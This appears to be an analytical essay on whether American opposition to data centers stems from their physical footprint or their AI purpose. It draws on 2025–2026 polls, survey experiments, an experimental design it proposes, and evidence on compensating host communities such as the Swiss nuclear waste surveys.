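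Masley attributes the backlash to press coverage. He lists well-known news outlets that ran stories between 2023 and 2025 about data centers' use of water and power, and argues that most readers had no reason to doubt them. Some of the claims were wrong, including the widely repeated one that data centers had raised electricity bills by 267%. That figure referred to a wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a recently closed nuclear plant in New York.

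Public attention to data centers grew at about the same time as opposition. Change Research found that most voters in early 2025 had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. *The Infrastructure Divide* shows that Google searches and Reddit posts about data centers rose sharply from 2025. Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

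Many of Masley's examples appeared while data centers were still popular, so coverage alone doesn't explain why opinion turned when it did. He suggests that the stories had already persuaded people that data centers were harmful before the construction boom brought proposals to their own towns. This is much the same mechanism as in the reply about AI, except that the beliefs are about water and power.

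Opponents of data centers have given much the same reasons all along, but more people are now opposed. In March 2025, 51% of voters supported data centers in their local area, yet energy demand already came up in nearly a third of the substantive answers when Change Research asked voters for comments.

### Opponents who live nowhere near one

Axios reports that only 8% of opponents in the Milltown poll said they knew of a data center near their home. The headline of Bove's article says only 8% "actually live near one", but the poll didn't ask that. Pew calculates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, so many people must have one nearby without knowing it. The 8% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the footprint isn't what bothers opponents.

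Bove reports that 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, the same share as among all respondents. Pew likewise found that people who live within five miles of an existing or planned data center have similar views of data centers' effects to people who live farther away.

These results are evidence against a simple footprint explanation, in which the people who bear the burden object the most, but not against the idea that people fear a future burden. Someone who lives four miles from an older data center in a city may never have noticed it, and we can learn little from their opinion about how people would feel beside a 1,700-acre campus. Most of those campuses haven't been built, so the people who expect to live near one don't yet. Customers who live far away can also face higher bills.

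Change Research's questions about different locations are more useful because a data center's purpose is the same wherever it is built. In April 2026, 53% of voters opposed building data centers nationally, 65% opposed them locally and about 73% opposed one near their own home. The roughly 20-point gap between national and near-home opposition must come from something local, such as noise, land or the view.

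However, opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, while opposition to one near home rose by about 33. If people had only become more worried about their own neighborhoods, national opposition should have risen much less. They must also have become more concerned about something that doesn't depend on living near a data center, such as AI, electricity prices or the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year. That concern combines a purpose of data centers, AI, with their environmental footprint.

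### Why stated reasons can't settle it

People find it hard to judge how much any one concern influenced them, and a pollster's wording can change their answers a great deal. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. These questions were about voting, but people face the same difficulty when they explain why they oppose a data center.

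Another weakness of lists of concerns is that worried people tend to agree with everything on them. In a July poll for the advocacy group ARI, 77% of voters were concerned about higher electricity bills, 77% about deals made without public input, 74% about water and 73% about industrial noise, according to *Data Center National Polling* (2026). These figures are within four points of each other, so they can't show which concern matters most. They do suggest that many people object to how officials approve data centers, and people could have that objection whatever a building's purpose or footprint.

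Counting what people write unprompted doesn't solve the problem either. *The Infrastructure Divide* sorted Reddit posts against data centers into four groups and found that 43% were mainly about scarce resources and 34% about secrecy and the approval process. But it classified posts as opposed if they raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health, which made resource complaints more likely to appear among the opposing posts. "Electricity" was also among the top terms in three of the four groups, so people with different grievances were using the same word.

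People who sincerely object to a data center's water use might accept the same water use for another purpose. Gallup would record the same answer whether or not they would, so the answer doesn't show whether their objection depends on what the water is for.

Researchers who compare data centers with other facilities avoid relying on people's own explanations, but so far they disagree. The Salata Institute at Harvard concluded from a November 2025 survey that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* concluded from an experiment in July that Americans who judge data centers are judging the AI industry.

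## Does support for a data center depend on what it is for?

Pollsters can also describe data centers in different ways and compare the answers. In August 2026 the think tank ITIF and Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,007 American adults whether they would support building more of each of four things in the United States.

| What to build more of | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
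| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centers for storing government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Office space for an American tech company's new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centers that train AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support was 20 points lower for data centers used to train AI than for those used for banking, streaming and photo storage. Support was 11 points lower and opposition was 9 points higher, so if the same people rated both uses, as few as 11% of them could have given different answers.

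The difference was twice as large among people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms as among those planning to vote Republican.

| Group | Banking, streaming and photos | Training AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | 20 points |
| Democratic voters | +14 | −12 | 26 points |
| Republican voters | +35 | +22 | 13 points |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | 23 points |

The AI laboratory is the most informative item because an office for researchers needs about as much water and power as any other office. Its net support was still 13 points below that of banking data centers, which have a far larger footprint. The mention of AI seems to reduce support even for a building with a small footprint. Some people may see no reason to want another technology company's office, but net support was +10 when Public First asked about an ordinary office complex in people's own communities,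 and people usually like a building less when it is local.

Storing government data also got less support than banking, although there is no obvious reason it would use more electricity. People may distrust what the government does with their data, or they may place more value on services they use every day.

### The least popular of ten developments

The same survey covered ten kinds of development in people's own communities.

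| Local development | Net support | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | +43 | 58% | 15% |
| Road | +30 | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farm | +25 | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | +21 | 44% | 23% |
| Wind farm | +21 | 43% | 22% |
| Train station | +18 | 43% | 25% |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 42% | 26% |
| Office complex | +10 | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or other electric infrastructure | +2 | 35% | 33% |
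| Data center | −20 | 26% | 46% |

When asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. The property company Redfin similarly found in July that 53% opposed an AI data center nearby (Stan, 2026, *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building*).

The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* attributes the backlash to dislike of six things, including AI, big technology companies, "big money" and new construction of any kind. ITIF's ranking suggests that a general dislike of construction is not the main cause, since the other nine developments all had more supporters than opponents.

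Location seems to matter about as much as purpose. A local data center with no stated use scored −20, while building more data centers in America to train AI scored −2. Moving a new data center into people's community lowers the score by 18 points if they assume it is for AI, and by 38 points if they assume it is for banking and photos.

Data centers have also lost support faster than other developments. In a similar poll that Public First conducted for POLITICO in January, 37% supported a data center within three miles of home and 36% supported a power plant (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). By August, support was 26% for a data center and 35% for a power plant. The January question specified a distance and the August one didn't, so differences of a few points may not reflect a change in opinion. Support for warehouses and shopping malls also fell, by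 six or seven points. But support for data centers fell by 11 points while support for power plants barely changed, which suggests that people had not simply turned against industrial development nearby. The growing size of data centers and concern about AI could both explain the drop.

### Americans compared with other countries

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides on the survey and related polls, calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats.

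AI does much the same things in every country, so its uses alone can't explain the difference. Americans may expect worse effects from AI, or trust the companies less. They may also have faced more proposals for very large sites.

In the United States, Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They also tend to be more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is much wider for data centers. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that they simply dislike everything, but it can't show that their view of AI came before their opposition to data centers.

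### Water use in the choice task

When people chose what sort of data center they would build, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. When Public First forced people to choose between considerations, they also focused on resources and costs, especially if they were inclined to oppose data centers. But Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, concluded that the opposition was "not just because of concerns about water and energy use" and also reflected growing concern about AI.

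These findings are compatible, because someone who wants no data center at all can still pick the one that uses the least water. As in the Swiss study of base stations, a choice task can show which option people mind least, but not whether they would accept it.

Water isn't always people's main environmental concern about data centers. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 people in which over 45% named electricity as their biggest environmental concern about data centers, 27% named water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. About 10% of the sample supported both a ban that would cover their county and a data center in that county. Some people evidently hadn't thought their answers through, so small differences between concerns don't mean much.

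### Similar rankings, opposite conclusions

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute compared data centers with three other facilities that people often don't want nearby. Researchers randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to consider one facility within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*).

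People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. They also rated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, town, state and country. They rated data centers lowest for local benefits. Data centers were also the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, and people thought they would help the country almost as much as nuclear plants would.

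When participants wrote down their thoughts, a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of them were skeptical. Thoughts about the nuclear plant mostly concerned safety. Participants also judged data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of developer, meaning the most willing to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead.

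The University of Virginia researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. One of the researchers, Maura Austin, said, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

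The results don't support such a broad conclusion. A warehouse and a data center differ in jobs, traffic, power, water and noise as well as in their association with AI. Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable but doesn't remove these differences between the buildings. The preference for warehouses could come entirely from the jobs, which would be a sensible reason because data centers employ few people.

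The benefits people expect also fit poorly with opposition to AI itself. Someone who thinks AI will harm the country would have little reason to expect a data center to do the country much good. The pattern looks more like a complaint that the town bears the burden while the gains go elsewhere. The low opinion of developers is about the operator. Both complaints concern purpose in the broad sense, but people could also make them about a data center that stores photographs.

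Each facility's group had about 200 people, too few to reliably detect a difference in support smaller than about 14 percentage points. The skepticism about data center jobs comes from about six people.

UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a larger survey of more than 3,200 adults, found that opponents talked mostly about resources. Their most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", although the question had described the data center as supporting AI. Nearly 80% gave at least some weight to all five factors on a list that included AI development, so the data don't point to AI as the main concern.

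Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist who also worked on the power line experiment, reached the opposite conclusion from a survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025. He found that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, as "a mix of benefits and burdens", according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), a nearby data center averaged 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a warehouse, 0.57 for an automobile factory and 0.37 for a petrochemical plant.

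In both studies, the warehouse came first, the data center third and a dirty facility last. The researchers drew opposite conclusions from similar rankings, but neither conclusion follows. Data centers could rank in the middle without people judging them by the same standards as factories, and below nuclear power without people judging AI.

Ansolabehere also found that people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The estimated gap shrank by about half after he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about quality of life were nearly three times as important to support as anything else he measured (Axios had reported that they were twice as important as beliefs about electricity prices).

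But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate the opinion it is supposed to explain. A resident who dislikes AI and one who dislikes noise could both say that a data center would make the town a worse place to live. Ansolabehere's list of effects didn't include AI, so the study couldn't have found that AI mattered.

The two studies also asked about jobs in different ways. Nearly two-thirds of people in the Harvard survey said a data center would create long-term jobs, while few in Virginia mentioned jobs unprompted. People may believe in the jobs when asked but rarely think about them otherwise. The timing also differed. The Virginia institute began its surveys in June 2026, when opposition was much higher.

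### Golf courses, homes and a smelter

YouGov conducted the Caltech experiment by Clark and Halsey in December 2025, a month after it conducted the Harvard survey. Over 60% of the Caltech sample opposed a local data center, while the average answer in the Harvard survey was neutral. Opinion can't have changed that much in a month, so the difference probably comes mostly from the questions and the samples.

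Clark and Halsey's description, from Caltech, mentioned AI training, 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while the Harvard survey included questions about jobs and growth as well as prices and pollution. Because the Caltech description drew attention to both the data center's purpose and its footprint, comparing it with the Harvard survey can't show which mattered more.

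Clark and Halsey randomly added comparisons for the data center's water and electricity use. Comparing the water use to that of seven golf courses makes it sound modest, because many towns have a golf course, while comparing the electricity use to that of 100,000 homes makes it sound enormous. Neither comparison changed opposition much, as we would expect if people object to something other than the quantity of water or power.

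This is not strong evidence that participants object to AI, though. Those who read about golf courses also read about the electricity, which may have worried them more. Those who read about the homes saw the smelter in the same sentence, so the researchers can't tell whether one comparison offset the other. Reading about millions of gallons may also have alarmed people so much that a later comparison couldn't reassure them.

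More than a quarter of respondents were unsure, so the small effect doesn't simply reflect a public whose minds were already made up.

### Clean power and President Trump

A data center's source of electricity can affect support more than its purpose does. Blue Rose Research and Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) describes a poll of 5,428 people about an AI data center near their community. Net support was +25 if it ran mainly on clean energy such as wind or solar, and −16 if it ran mainly on fossil fuels. This 41-point difference, with the purpose unchanged, is about twice the difference between banking and AI in ITIF's survey.

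Emissions are part of the footprint, so this result gives the footprint explanation some support, but much of the effect probably reflects what people think about climate change and about each source of energy. The difference was 73 points among liberals, 46 among moderates and only 13 among conservatives, even though smoke from a gas plant is equally unhealthy for all three groups. Similar attitudes probably explain why Americans preferred a power line for wind and solar farms to an identical one for coal.

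Support in the same poll also varied with the wording of the question. When people chose among general statements about AI data centers close to where people live, 16% supported them even near their own community, and 52% did not support them at all. But 53% supported one near their community if it ran on clean energy. Either clean energy changes many people's minds, or the question led them to focus on energy and overlook other concerns.

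Support was also lower when the question mentioned President Trump. In POLITICO's January poll, half of Americans supported a plan to build more data centers in the country, but fewer supported a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. Support fell from 49% to 28% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 36% to 15% among people undecided about the midterms.

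The second question added AI as well as Trump, as the political scientist Barry Rabe pointed out to Plautz and Marshall. When ITIF surveyed Democratic voters in August without mentioning Trump, support was 12 points lower for training AI than for banking. If AI had the same effect in January, it would account for about 12 points of the 21-point fall among Harris voters, and Trump for the other nine. This is only a guess, because the polls were seven months apart and the January comparison had no stated purpose.

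The shares in support give a common scale for comparing these results.

| Change in the question | Fall in the share who support |
|---|---|
| From banking, streaming and photos to training AI | 11 points |
| From clean energy to fossil fuels | 22 points |
| From no stated reason to Trump's push to develop AI | 12 points among men, 15 among women |

Other descriptions of a data center also move opinion, and some may move it more than purpose does. Plautz and Marshall also report that support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills.

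### What "training AI" tells people

ITIF's survey comes closer than the others to changing only the data center's purpose, although some people may have pictured a bigger building for AI. The question also compared three familiar services, including online video and banking, with training AI models, an industrial process few people have taken part in. Some of the 20-point difference could therefore reflect the lack of an obvious benefit rather than an objection to AI. A fairer comparison would describe AI by something people use it for, such as answering medical questions or reading X-rays.

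Some people may have learned what a data center is from the question itself. In POLITICO's January poll, about a quarter of respondents didn't know a data center's main function or got it wrong. The wrong options included a place where the public plays virtual reality games and a factory for phones and computers. A description that mentions banking corrects such mistakes and also makes the building sound useful.

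It is also unclear whether the difference would be as large near people's homes, because ITIF asked about purpose only for the country as a whole. Purpose might matter less near homes if noise and land use outweigh everything else, or more if a local proposal makes people think harder about why anyone needs the building.

Several of the organizations behind this research have a stake in the answer. ITIF's president argues that America can't lead in AI while opposing data centers. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy. The Virginia institute treats data centers as vital to national security. Axios reports that Milltown Partners, whose May poll linked opposition to attitudes toward AI, advises leading AI labs.

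This doesn't make their figures wrong, but it influences what they choose to test. Pollsters can only find the effects of what they vary, such as a data center's energy source or its purpose. The Rainey Center tested eight arguments in favor of data centers and found that arguments about taxes, jobs and fighting inflation all did better than one about competition with China. An argument that data centers bring their own power and recycle water had a net score of 37%, which, like the 31% figure that Masley retracted, measures shifts in opinion rather than support.

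### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would describe the same building to everyone, state its footprint, and randomly vary only what the computers do. Participants could read about a finished data center two miles from their home that draws 100 megawatts. County inspectors have measured its water use over a year of full operation, and its noise at the nearest house at 45 decibels. The operator, the number of jobs, the taxes and the source of electricity are the same whichever tenant rents the building. The owner has two equally good offers from tenants and chooses between them by drawing lots.

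The company that wins the draw stores records in one version and trains AI in the other. Drawing lots makes people less likely to assume that the AI company chose the site because the town was weak or the electricity was cheap. People might still expect the AI company to expand, so the lease would have to rule out expansion for either tenant.

The experiment should vary who benefits separately. A hospital can store records or train an AI system to read scans, and so can an advertising company. That gives four versions:

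| | Stores records | Trains AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Patient files | A system that reads scans |
| **Advertising company** | Customer files | A system that targets ads |

If people care only about the physical burden, all four versions should get the same support. If they care mostly about who benefits, both hospital versions should get more support than both advertising versions. If they object to AI itself, support should be lower even for the hospital's AI system.

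Researchers should also ask participants how much they think the noise would bother them. All participants read that the noise level is 45 decibels, so if those told the data center is for AI expect to be more annoyed, their disapproval may be making the noise seem worse. To test whether some people would object to AI regardless of any improvements, the researchers could describe to some participants a silent building that runs on solar power and recycled water, and see whether support still differs between AI and records.

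Another group should read ITIF's original short descriptions, applied to a local building. If support for an AI data center were 11 points lower than for one that holds records with the short descriptions, but only 6 points lower when everyone reads the full details, then about 5 of the 11 points would come from what people had assumed about the building and its operator, and the other 6 from the data center's purpose.

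Such an experiment would need many more participants than most existing ones. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support. They would need about 3,000 in each of four groups, or 12,000 in all, to detect whether a difference of that size appears for hospitals but not for advertising companies. The Virginia institute has collected more than 7,300 responses across its studies, so an experiment of this size would be expensive but possible.

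Researchers have also tried using AI agents in place of residents. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites a 2025 study in which the agents raised much the same topics as real people, but their answers varied significantly with the model and the region. The agents can't replace human respondents, though they might help researchers draft the descriptions.

The hardest problem for an experiment is getting participants to believe the description of the data center. In *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes residents who answered claims about cooling systems, taxes and jobs with "I don't believe them." Participants who distrust AI companies may assume that the real building would be louder and use more water than described. Researchers should therefore ask everyone afterward how much power and water they think it would use. If the answers differ between the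 AI and records versions, the experiment will have measured reactions to purpose and to assumed resource use together, as the existing polls do.

Researchers could test whether a data center's purpose affects support for it by studying Bitcoin mines that are about to become AI data centers, rather than asking people about hypothetical buildings. They could survey the neighbors before the owner announces the change and again once the new computers are running, and measure the noise at the same houses both times.

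## Can paying for the footprint win opponents over?

A developer who wants a permit for a data center can install quieter fans, pay for new power lines or give the neighbors money. Such offers should reduce opposition based on the data center's footprint more than opposition based on its purpose, and an offer of money may even offend people who object to the purpose. In the formula *b* − *c* − *m*, quieter fans lower the burden *c* and money adds to the benefit *b*, but neither changes *m*, the objection to the purpose itself.

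### Values people refuse to trade

People with a protected value should be the hardest to win over. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca theorized in *Protected Values* (1997) that these values are rules about what people may do, rather than judgments about results. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner give the example of people who think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. Such people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

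Researchers detect a protected value by describing an action and asking whether it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or never acceptable no matter how great the benefits. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, and 57% of the answers were "never". The share ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. An interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They could do so about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their "never" answers.

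People therefore stuck to most of their refusals after a simple challenge. In later experiments, though, fewer people refused outright when the harm was small or unlikely. The method of measurement also matters. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, people with protected values paid less attention than others to the amount of harm under one method, but more under another.

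### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

The best-known evidence that payment can backfire comes from Switzerland. In spring 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a region where the authorities were considering a nuclear waste repository whether they would permit its construction in their own community. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) reports that 50.8% said yes, 44.9% were opposed and 4.3% did not care where it went.

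The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community. They told 117 people that the payment would be 2,500 Swiss francs per person per year, 102 that it would be 5,000, and 86 that it would be 7,500. The median household income was 5,250 francs a month, so at the highest rate a couple would have received almost a quarter of a typical household's annual income.

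Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the payment made no significant difference. The same 305 people answered both questions, so at least 80 of them must have stopped saying yes when offered payment. In a separate survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had crowded out civic duty. The country has to put its waste somewhere, and a resident who agrees to take it for that reason is performing a public service. Once the government offers to pay, agreeing looks more like a sale. Frey and Jegen suggest that people may also feel the payment is an attempt to control them, or that nobody appreciates their willingness to help.

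The answers give less support to two other explanations, that people took a generous offer as a sign of danger or that they were holding out for more money. Only about 6% of respondents linked the size of the payment to the size of the risk, and when the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted.

The survey's second question introduced a decision by the national parliament as well as a payment, and no comparison group heard about only one of them, so their effects can't be separated. Some people may have resented parliament's involvement more than the money.

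The result is also weak evidence about objections to purpose, since half of the respondents had accepted the repository before anyone mentioned payment. Payment can crowd out a sense of duty only if people have one. Frey and Jegen make a similar point about laboratory experiments, where a reward can't reduce people's interest in a task that already bores them. Few people are likely to feel a duty to host a technology company's data center, so paying them would destroy less goodwill.

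### How the Swiss voted

The actual votes on the Swiss repository went differently from the survey. In 1994 the nuclear industry agreed to pay Wolfenschiessen, the town chosen as the site, 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years. The canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same amount, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. The town voted 63% in favor, but in June 1995 the canton voted 52.5% against, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*.

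The town had about 2,000 residents, so its payment came to about 1,750 francs a year per resident. The canton had about 35,000, so the free power was worth only about 100 francs per resident. In 2002 the canton rejected even a test tunnel, with 57.5% against, while the town, which would have gained financially, was again in favor, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The people with the most to gain voted yes to a real offer. They might have done so without the money, but the offer didn't cause the collapse in support we would expect from the survey. The payment would also have gone to the town's budget rather than to individuals, which may have made it seem less like a bribe.

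### When payment has worked

In July 2003 a South Korean minister said that each household on Wido Island would receive 300 million to 500 million won ($275,000 to $450,000) for hosting a nuclear waste site. Two days later the government said it would offer local projects instead, according to NS Energy. Violent protests in the surrounding county then blocked the plan for the waste site.

In 2005 the government let four areas compete for a waste site and promised it to the one with the highest share of votes in favor. Gyeongju won with 89.5% on a turnout of 70.8%, and received a special subsidy of 300 billion won, according to Atomic Insights' *Gyeongju, South Korea wins competitive referendum for waste storage facility*. The city had about 270,000 people, so the subsidy came to a little over 1 million won per resident. For a household of three, that is about 1% of the smallest sum the minister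 had mentioned.

The vote may have mattered more than the amount of money, because residents could refuse the site and other areas wanted it. But the government had also ruled out storing spent nuclear fuel there, which made the footprint less frightening.

American evidence on nuclear waste is less encouraging. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) found that an offer of annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition among 1,001 Nevadans. Their willingness to accept the repository depended on the risk they saw to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy. Frey and Jegen report that a developer in Pennsylvania offered jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices to any township that volunteered for a radioactive waste site, and none volunteered. The US Department of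 Energy's *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities* (2013) reports modest gains in support from substantial payments.

Payments for wind farms work better, but mostly on people who weren't opposed in the first place. In *Can't buy me acceptance?* (2022), a German study, financial benefits raised acceptance most among supporters, somewhat less among people with weak preferences, and barely at all among the small group of opponents. This is a problem for data center developers, because a majority of people oppose a local data center.

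Support also depends on the form of payment. In a Swedish survey, making developers pay property taxes to the host area improved general attitudes to wind power more than any other policy, according to Uppsala University. An offer that every developer has to make is also harder to see as a bribe. In another experiment, people supported a wind farm more when they read that the law required the developer to provide community benefits than when the benefits were voluntary.

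### What would it cost to buy support?

In June 2026, the UVA National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a data center in their area, including some who had no opinion. The institute asked those 2,642 to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and to say how large it would have to be for them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would need more than $1 million. It is unclear whether the 22% includes people who said that no amount would be enough.

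The institute calculated that a $10,000 rebate for every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. If respondents answered accurately, the rebate would persuade half of the non-supporters, who made up about 82% of the sample. Support would then rise from about 18% to 59%. A developer who needed only a bare majority could pay less.

The rebate would be expensive but not unreasonable. Estimates from 2025 put the cost of an AI data center, including the chips, at about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. A 100-megawatt data center would therefore cost $3.5 billion to $6 billion, and the rebate would add 4% to 7% to that cost.

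But hypothetical prices are weak evidence of what people would accept. Respondents lose nothing by naming a high price, and those who expect a negotiation have a reason to start high. Few people have had to value a data center, so many probably chose a round number. The question also asked what would make them "willing to say" they supported it, and a person could take the rebate and still vote against the project. Baron (1997) warns in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often state values without considering the quantity involved, and that some of their answers express moral opinions about actions.

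People may also ask for a high price because they fear their home will lose value. Someone who expects a $400,000 house to lose 5% of its value would need $20,000 to break even, whatever they thought of AI. The median price rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000 to $25,000 for those earning $75,000 to $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. This fits the explanation, since richer people tend to own more expensive homes, but they may also find $10,000 less tempting.

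House prices can't easily explain demands for more than $1 million, because most American homes are worth far less. About 18% of the whole sample made these demands, which look more like refusals. That is well below the 45% of Americans who would ban genetically modified food whatever its benefits, although the two questions are too different for a close comparison. A refusal also doesn't show that someone objects to AI, because a parent who thinks a data center will make a child ill might refuse any price too.

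### Removing the burden

A developer can also try to remove a burden instead of paying people to put up with it. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) cites a poll by the think tank Third Way about data centers that would use no water and add nothing to other customers' electricity costs. Only 43% of Americans supported building them in their state, and 41% were opposed. Some opponents may have been thinking of noise or land, which the question left unchanged, and others may not have believed the promise.

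Distrust was common among the 100 swing voters whom Third Way and Impact Research questioned online that June. The voters watched the investor Kevin O'Leary tell the commentator Tucker Carlson that a planned AI campus in Utah would create 2,000 long-term jobs. Carlson asked whether those jobs justified AI's impact on other American workers, and the voters overwhelmingly sided with him. Sagatelova and Becker conclude that opposition has more to do with distrust of corporations and government than with feelings about AI. But Carlson asked about AI's effects, so the voters' reaction is also evidence that purpose matters. One voter agreed with him for a different reason, expecting only a handful of local jobs to last.

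Companies have started to make broader promises about their footprint. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, replace more water than they use, and stop asking for cuts in local property taxes. National opposition continued to rise, but this is a poor test of the pledge because it covered only one company's sites and many people had probably never heard of it.

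A promise to cover grid costs can also leave some costs out. Kassir (2026), in *A Question of Fit*, explains that a developer may pay for the substation and the line to its site while other customers pay for the extra capacity the site requires. Even if the developer pays for all of this, its demand may still raise the price of electricity for everyone. Special rates for large customers and minimum payments can protect other customers from much of the infrastructure cost, especially if the utility sets them before it agrees to serve the site.

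### Tucson and Saline Township

Near Tucson, Arizona, the developer Beale Infrastructure offered to build an 18-mile pipeline so that its planned data center, Project Blue, could use reclaimed water. Beale needed the city to annex the site before it could get city water, but the city council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025. Beale then switched to a cooling system that would use very little water. Opponents kept fighting the project, with more emphasis on its electricity use. State regulators approved its power contract that December despite the opponents' objections.

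The change in emphasis doesn't prove that residents' complaints about water were a cover for opposition to AI. Kassir notes that some low-water cooling systems use substantially more electricity in hot weather, so reducing water use may have made the electricity problem worse.

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a rezoning request for a data center that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled the next month. The company agreed to limit noise, use a cooling system that recirculates water, and pay about $14 million toward fire departments, farmland preservation and other community projects. That is roughly $6,000 for each of the township's 2,300 or so residents, though some of the money would also help neighboring areas. Hundreds of people still protested the project that December.

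Opposition continued in both places despite the concessions, but protests can't show how many residents changed their minds. Saline Township is also a poor test of a voluntary deal, because its board agreed under pressure from a lawsuit.

### Which part of the opposition is negotiable?

Electricity bills are probably the best place for a developer to start. Kassir reports that telling people about possible property-tax savings raised support relatively little until they also learned that electricity rates had apparently not risen. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 58.8% of people said they would think about higher energy or water prices if someone proposed a data center nearby, while 26.7% mentioned more tax revenue. A cleaner power supply may also help, since Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers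 in their community generally* (2026) found voters receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar.

Tax revenue may persuade few people because they don't notice what it pays for. The Washington Examiner's *Data centers generate billions. So why is your tax bill going up?* argues that local governments collect large revenues from data centers, but residents struggle to identify what they have received from them. Opposition is also more common where data centers already operate, according to the Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. If tax revenue alone won people over, we would expect opposition to be less common in those places.

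The polls allow a very rough estimate of how many opponents could be won over. About 65% of Americans in the Virginia survey opposed a local data center. If only the 18% who demanded more than $1 million can't be won over, about seven-tenths of opponents could be. If the 41% who opposed even a data center that used no water and cost ratepayers nothing can't be won over either, the share is closer to four-tenths. The true share could lie outside this range, because the polls asked different questions and neither tested a real offer.

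A payment can compensate for a project's footprint, but it also changes who benefits, so the negotiable part of the opposition isn't necessarily about the footprint. Someone who would accept $10,000 might want compensation for the noise or a share of the profits.

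## What coalitions does this predict around frontier AI, and which have formed?

A developer can offer a neighbor quieter fans or a share of the profits, but it can't offer to stop AI from taking jobs. The political coalitions we should expect therefore depend on whether opponents mostly mind the footprint or the purpose.

| | If opposition is about footprint | If opposition is about purpose |
|---|---|---|
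| Where opponents live | Mostly near existing or planned sites | Anywhere |
| Who joins | People who share a burden, whatever their politics | Groups with different fears about AI |
| What they demand | Better terms | Limits on AI, with disputes over which limits |
| What happens when a project moves or pays | Opposition fades | Opposition continues |

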